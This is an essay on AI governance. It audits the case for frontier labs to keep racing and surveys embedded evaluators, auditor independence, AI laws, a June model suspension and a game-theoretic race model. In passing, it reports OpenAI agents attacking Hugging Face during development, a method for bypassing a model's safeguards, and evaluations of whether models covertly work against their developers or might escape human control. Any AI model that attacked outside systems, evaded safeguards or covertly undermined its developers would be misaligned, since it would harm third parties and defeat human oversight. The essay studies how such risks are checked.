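(Some analysts in the second group didn't leave enough working for the researchers to judge.)

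The method made analysts more likely to question their assumptions, but not noticeably more likely to be right. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in it followed its rule of counting just the evidence against a hypothesis. The trained analysts became much better at recognising which facts were informative, but their probabilities were no more accurate. The probabilities they gave the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177%, compared with 154% in the other group.

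This trial was small and used a tidy, artificial problem. ACH might do better on real problems, though Dhami and colleagues doubt it because those are harder and their evidence is less reliable. In 2020 Karvetski and Mandel tested the method on 227 people, using evidence of varying reliability, and again found that it didn't make people's probability estimates more coherent.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Doing that and then averaging all 50 analysts' figures reduced it by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. An AI company could ask several people to estimate its risk separately before they discuss it, then average their estimates, though averaging won't remove a bias they all share.

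### An audit of the five premises

The table below shows how a company at the frontier could audit its own case for staying there. The thresholds are illustrative, and a company using the table should choose its own before looking at any results.

| Premise | What would lower confidence | Threshold | Date | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whoever abstains | Developers outside the three leading companies fall further behind | Their best model is more than 18 months behind, on tests chosen now | 31 December 2027 | Anyone who can run the released models |
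| Developers differ enough in care to matter | The company's models misbehave nearly as often as its rivals' | Its rate of serious misbehaviour is less than a third below the average of its two closest rivals | 30 June 2027 | Evaluators with equal access to all three companies' models |
| A careful developer needs a place at the frontier | Leading companies copy safety practices that began elsewhere | At least half of the practices that two or more of them newly adopt came from universities, governments or trailing companies | 31 December 2027 | Researchers who read the published policies and interview staff |
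| The good it does exceeds the harm of racing | Rivals shorten their safety testing after the company releases a model | The median time they spend on testing falls by more than 25% | Six months after the company's next frontier release | Rivals' employees and evaluators with inside access |
| It will use its position as promised | The company loosens a written commitment when it is about to bind | One such change | 30 June 2027, then every six months | Directors and employees, and the public if the company publishes its policies |

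None of these observations would refute a premise. For example, rivals might shorten their testing because they had automated it. The company should therefore also decide in advance how much each result would matter. Suppose it is 80% confident that developers differ enough in how careful they are, and it puts the probability of crossing the threshold in the second row at 0.2 if that is true and 0.6 if it is false. Crossing the threshold should then lower the company's confidence to about 57%, and not crossing it should raise that confidence to about 89%.

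If the company is also 80% confident in each of the other premises and treats them all as independent, a bad result in the second row alone would lower its confidence in the whole argument from about 33% to about 23%, and a good one would raise it to about 36%.

A company could choose thresholds that it will almost certainly never cross, but staying within them should barely raise its confidence in the premise. Suppose it is 80% confident, and the probability that it won't cross a threshold is 0.99 if the premise is true and 0.95 if it is false. Not crossing the threshold should then raise its confidence only to about 81%. The company should publish these probabilities along with the thresholds so that readers can tell how hard the test is. It should also say what it will do if it crosses a threshold, such as postponing its next frontier training run until it has published a new case for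 going ahead.

Critics can fill in the same table. Someone who thinks Anthropic does more harm than good might agree to think better of the company if its models misbehaved half as often as its rivals' and those rivals began to spend longer on testing. If a critic can't name any result that would change their mind, their reasoning is self-sealing, just as a company's would be.

### The same argument from a distrusted rival

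Suppose an Anthropic employee reads an announcement that OpenAI is dropping a promise to pause. OpenAI explains that advanced AI is coming anyway, that OpenAI is more careful than its competitors, that it can influence them only while it is in the lead, and that stopping alone would give the lead to someone worse.

The employee should accept the claims that somebody will build advanced AI and that influence requires a place at the frontier, because Anthropic relies on both. They will probably object that OpenAI isn't careful enough and can't be trusted to keep its promises. OpenAI's own account of its safety work wouldn't satisfy them. They would want outsiders to run the same tests on both companies' models, and somebody other than OpenAI's leaders to decide when the risk was too high. An OpenAI employee could reasonably ask the same of Anthropic.

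One company may still be more trustworthy than the other. Anthropic could pass the test by pointing to differences that strangers can verify, such as sacrifices that OpenAI didn't match. But each company is also part of the "somebody" in the other's argument. If each says it would stop if the other did, neither can treat the other's racing as fixed until it has seriously tried to reach an agreement.

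The test also applies to governments. Amodei wrote in June that a coalition of democracies would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed committed to repression. If Beijing proposed a coalition that would deny chips to the United States until it accepted the coalition's standards, and promised that the whole world could eventually join, most Americans would see that as a threat, however sincere the promise.

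A supporter of Amodei's plan could answer that voters in democracies can remove their leaders and courts can overrule them. This is the right kind of answer because anyone can check it. But Amodei also warns that existing legal and constitutional protections are "not fully equipped" to stop someone from using powerful AI as a tool of autocracy. If he is right, the difference he relies on could shrink when it matters most, and democracies would have to strengthen those protections before they could rely on this answer.

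### Revising a condition without emptying it

People who write stopping conditions years in advance may be wrong about which risks will matter. Amodei says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own scaling policy. He warns that a company with a fixed list of requirements can end up devoting 95% of its compliance effort to ones that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He connects this with the Collingridge dilemma, in which the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

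This is a good objection to long, detailed lists, but a weaker one to a few conditions that describe outcomes, such as a model breaking into computers that its developer doesn't own. Such a condition applies whether the cause is a bad configuration, a goal the model has learned, or something nobody has thought of. A company can also decide in advance how it will change its conditions, so the possibility that one will need changing isn't a reason to have none.

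A company should start by writing down what each condition is for. Suppose the purpose is to stop development if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company measures this with a set of written questions. If the questions are too easy, it can replace them with laboratory tests without changing the purpose. Dropping the purpose because the laboratory tests are expensive would be a different decision, and the company should say so.

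A good revision can also make stopping less likely. Imagine that there is a 10% chance that the company's next model is dangerous:

| | Old condition | New condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping if the model is dangerous | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of stopping if the model is safe | 17% | 3% |
| Overall chance of stopping | About 20% | About 10% |

The new condition halves the chance of a pause but is more likely to stop a dangerous model, so it is an improvement. If it had cut the chance of stopping a dangerous model from 50% to 20%, the company would have weakened its promise, no matter how many false alarms it also removed. Critics would miss this difference if they treated every drop in the chance of a pause as a betrayal, and so would a company that called every loosened rule a technical correction.

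The company will be tempted to choose figures that make its revision look good. It can reduce that temptation by changing conditions only before it has test results for the model they will apply to. If it finds a fault later, the old condition should still apply to that model, and the new one should start with the next model. For a while, it can also run both the old and new tests and publish what the old one would have required.

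Following that rule could delay a company by months if a test is plainly broken. An exception is reasonable if someone who doesn't gain from the release approves the exception and the company publishes the reason at the time. When a test is inconclusive about whether a model is dangerous, the company should follow a default it chose before the test, since afterwards it will have a strong reason to interpret the uncertainty in its own favour.

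The company should also record whether each revision to its rules makes it easier or harder to continue. Five in a row that made it easier would be suspicious, because if honest corrections were equally likely to go either way, that would happen only about 3% of the time. They might not be equally likely, for example if the company deliberately started with very strict rules, but then it should have said so when it wrote them.

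## What outsiders can check and enforce

When a company writes its own stopping conditions, runs the tests and judges the results, everyone else has to take its word for the outcome. Outsiders need an external check, meaning a person or body outside the company's control that can inspect, publish, block or penalise what the company does. Its value depends on what it can see, whether it can publish without permission, whether it can stop anything, and who pays or appoints it.

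Nearly all existing checks test whether a model is safe or whether a company has followed its own rules. The results help assess two of the five premises, that developers differ in care and that a careful one will keep its promises. They provide little evidence about whether somebody would build advanced AI anyway, whether influence requires a place at the frontier, or whether a company does more good than harm by racing.

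### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem.

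In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access." Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

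METR soon found a difference between the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's risk report that outsiders could not have discovered. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, and the company acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but concluded that they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but a reader would not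 have guessed how close to 2 the company's own estimate was.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which few checks attempt. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks and included some fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

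These figures are relevant to the premise that a careful company does more good than harm by racing, because they show how much speed its defenders have to account for. They don't show how much faster Anthropic has made its rivals. They also don't show that Amodei ignored his September call for a slower pace, because most of the acceleration came before it.

Readers can't examine most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company would say this whether it was worried about a race or wanted to protect its commercial secrets. METR did publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't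 discuss. Deeper access seems to have come with heavier redaction. In an earlier pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with a different task and different limits:

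| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
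| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication. Altman had promised employee-level access in September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of partners, but argues that the programme doesn't provide this access. Several safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

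Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. It may not publish results about internal models. This is the most serious restriction, because a company's most capable models are often the ones it hasn't released.

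Outsiders can learn a good deal from a company's refusals to confirm what its staff said, if evaluators have the right to disclose those refusals. Suppose OpenAI would confirm 95% of the reassuring things its staff told Apollo Research and only 50% of the alarming ones. It would then be ten times as likely to refuse after an alarming statement as after a reassuring one. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether a clean report had been censored.

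None of the evaluators can stop a training run. Apollo Research admits in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the whole exercise "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Better access wouldn't solve this. It is therefore easier for an evaluator to establish that a company followed its safety policy than that the policy keeps anyone safe.

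METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could run the same tests on both companies' models and publish the comparison, which neither company can do credibly by itself. The comparison would be the best evidence yet on whether developers differ much in how careful they are.

### Who chooses the evaluators

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR has only about 35 employees. It refuses cash from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could end the arrangement with METR at any time.

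These are good reasons for caution, but METR's record suggests that its reviews are still of some use. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and said publicly that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. But friendship is more likely to affect a reviewer's close judgements than their arithmetic, and many judgements about acceleration are close.

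An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how to make auditors more independent. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms often reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a different system that they tested on about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under this system, auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

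Much like the Gujarat factories before the experiment, AI companies currently choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI also vets the evaluators' individual staff. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation, says that both companies sought control over what auditors could publish. A public body could instead assign evaluators and charge every developer a fee to pay for them. Deception in a model is much harder to measure than pollution, though, so repeat measurements would catch fewer mistakes.

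Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. Even with that independence, bank supervision sometimes fails. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. The examiners had seen many of the problems, but their agency had been too slow to make the bank fix them.

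### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

Most of the bodies with the formal power to take a company out of the race belong to the company itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can replace most of the board, could ask whether Anthropic should still be racing, a question no evaluator has the authority to decide. But the trust can't halt a training run directly. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule the company's managers, and according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees could overrule the trust. The public also learns little about what the trustees ask or conclude.

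OpenAI's foundation appoints the directors of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that power in 2025 when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, so state officials have some basis for objecting if the committee becomes a formality. This is stronger on paper than anything METR has, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and lost its own seats soon afterwards, which shows that a legal power has little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept its use.

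Anthropic's public listing requires it to disclose important facts to investors and lets shareholders sue if it misleads them. This makes false safety claims riskier for the company, which helps outsiders test whether it keeps its promises. But investors mostly want to know about threats to their money, and the company can satisfy them by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

Listing also makes it much easier to enforce a public benefit corporation's mission in court. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need 2% of the shares to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the mission. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion. But courts give directors wide discretion, and people endangered by the company can't bring such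 a suit unless they own shares. Listing also lets employees see every day what a pause would cost them, and directors who approved a long one would face many unhappy investors.

### What the law allows officials to do

Officials in most places can demand documents more easily than they can stop a model. The federal bills in the table are proposals, as Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026):

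| Law or body | What officials can see | What they can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
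| EU rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents and, on request, the model itself | Make a company restrict or withdraw a model, or fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing centre | Models that companies agree to share | Test and advise | Operating |
| FRONTIER Act | Results of evaluations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | House proposal |
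| MONITOR Act | Advanced models before release | Approve or refuse their release | Senate proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Companies' work, through government evaluators on site | Block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own published framework. The fine is small, though. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, so a $1 million fine would have equaled about half an hour of that spending. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that binds them. Calvin accused Anthropic of doing this when it wrote a separate compliance framework.

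The European Union has much stronger powers, but they apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A developer could keep its best model for its own research, or sell it only elsewhere.

The federal testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, depends on companies' cooperation and can't block anything itself. The publication Transformer criticised official testing in April 2026 in the headline *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

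All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the only one that would let officials limit the pace of development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is about as long as Amodei thinks it might take to build powerful AI.

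### Nineteen days in June

The US government has shown it can stop people from using a model without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

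Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up only voluntary oversight. Anthropic said the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards was narrow and that other models already on sale carried the same risk. The suspension lasted nineteen days. According to SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, it ended after a government agency reviewed and approved the thresholds of the model's cybersecurity filters. SpeechMap calls those filters "de facto regulation" because Anthropic can no longer loosen them freely.

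This order was the fastest and strongest external check that any AI company had faced, and it weakens the claim that no legitimate authority can act in time. It was also blunt, cutting off allied governments that were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. A week earlier, the administration had issued a memorandum insisting that no vendor be able to cut off the United States in the same way. The order restricted two finished models but did not limit what Anthropic could train next.

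It is hard to tell whether the government was protecting the public or punishing a company it had fought with in February. Amazon, whose warning reportedly led to the order, also sells its own AI. Outsiders could test the two explanations by watching whether officials also act against similar flaws in other companies' models, as they would if they cared mainly about the danger.

### The White House Accord and the speed of the race

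On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish their audits, and it doesn't cover how fast they develop AI.

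In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models how such an agreement would affect the race. Three identical labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers. The danger rises as models become more capable, especially if they improve quickly, but falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If they avoid one, a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize worth half the industry's value.

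Gan took the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the labs spend half of their computing power on capabilities, take 18 months to finish and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then calculated that a one-year lead must multiply a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 2.5 for labs to choose that speed.

A lab in the model slows down only if the extra safety is worth what it gives up. Let V be the amount by which one more month of development, at every lab, would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the total danger added up over time. (A cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.) A racing lab accepts the extra month only if

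V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Cutting the hazard by that much would lower a 75% risk to about 73%.

Under a common rule that bound every lab, no lab could use the month to get ahead, and together they would count the whole danger instead of a third each. They would accept the delay if V were at least r, or 0.25%. Racing labs therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for each month. Gan's results follow from this difference:

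| What the labs do | Computing power spent on capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One nearly stops and the others race | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All race, but each spends 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule delays them by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule has no time limit | 0.06% | 6% |

With an unlimited common rule, the labs take 69 months instead of 18. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, the rule lowers that chance to about 4%.

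Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because every lab would still gain as much from speeding up. If audits pushed each lab to spend five times as much on safety, the labs would respond by racing faster. But the chance of catastrophe would still fall by 21 percentage points, so audits could be very valuable without slowing anybody down. The model probably also exaggerates how much faster the labs would race, because it ignores what customers pay. It lets labs use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capabilities, which leaves none for customers.

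The finding about audits also follows largely from how Gan represents them. In the model, the labs already know how dangerous their work is, so an audit can't reveal anything new. A real audit might uncover a danger that persuades a company, its customers or a government to slow down. The 75% figure is an input borrowed from a scenario, and if the true risk at full speed were below about 12%, the model couldn't explain why labs race as fast as Gan assumes. The model does show that better safety checks don't remove the commercial reason to race, and this result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

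Two other results bear on the safe-leader argument. If one lab nearly stops, its rivals slow down somewhat and the risk falls by 18 points. That is only about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves, but it is well above the roughly zero effect Kaplan suggested a lone pause would have. Gan finds that with a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to modest restraint. Adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. The model treats all labs as equally careful, and a more careful third lab would add less risk, but its founders would have to explain how their care makes up for an effect of that kind.

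Gan finds one other way to slow the labs, which is for all of them to publish every discovery about capabilities immediately, so that nobody can get ahead. Gan's model doesn't account for the foreign rivals and criminals who would also receive the discoveries.

### Courts and whistleblowers

Courts can force companies to hand over documents and can punish broken promises, but only if someone with the right to sue does so in time. The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI never decided whether the company had abandoned its mission. Even so, the lawsuit gave the public a better view of the founders' reasoning than any audit has. Judges can also assess a particular injury or contract much more easily than they can decide whether an industry is moving too fast.

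Employees see problems earlier than courts do. SB 53 forbids large developers from retaliating against staff who work on the most serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But much of what outsiders need to know doesn't involve breaking any law, and an employee may be unsure whether a worry is serious enough for the law to protect them.

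Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, described that uncertainty in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies. They wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. The letter gives only their side. If they are right about their colleagues' fear, it will also weaken the embedded evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

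### When the checks can't be trusted

One could still object that outside checks have the same faults as the companies. Industries capture their regulators, politicians use safety rules against companies they dislike, and AI companies help design the audits they will face. The signatories of the White House Accord, for example, will meet regularly to set the standards for their own safety work.

This is a good reason not to rely on any one check. Suppose three checks each have a 40% chance of missing a serious problem. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is about 6%. If they share friends, funders and methods, that chance could be close to 40%. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, one of Apollo's founders later joined OpenAI, and few other organisations have the skill to do this work. A regulator with its own experts would add more protection than another nonprofit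 from the same circle, even if its experts were less skilled.

Emergency powers need limits because officials could abuse them for political ends. A law could combine the court review in Anthropic's draft bill with the speed Mowshowitz wanted by letting officials block a model immediately but ending the block after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Officials would have to publish their reasons and apply the same standard to every developer. In June there was no such deadline, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the people who had issued the order.

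Companies and their critics can also interpret outside checks in a self-sealing way. A company might advertise favourable audits and dismiss unfavourable ones as immature science, while a critic might trust every unfavourable audit and dismiss every favourable one as the work of an auditor under the company's influence. Before an audit begins, each should say whether they accept the auditor and what they would conclude from either result.

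Outsiders still have no regular way to check whether a careful company makes the race worse. METR's study of Anthropic's pace comes closest. If evaluators repeated it at every leading developer, and recorded how each company's testing time and research spending changed after a rival's release, they could begin to estimate the harm that supporters of the safe-leader argument ask everyone to accept. The companies already hold most of the data, but the White House Accord does not require them to share it.
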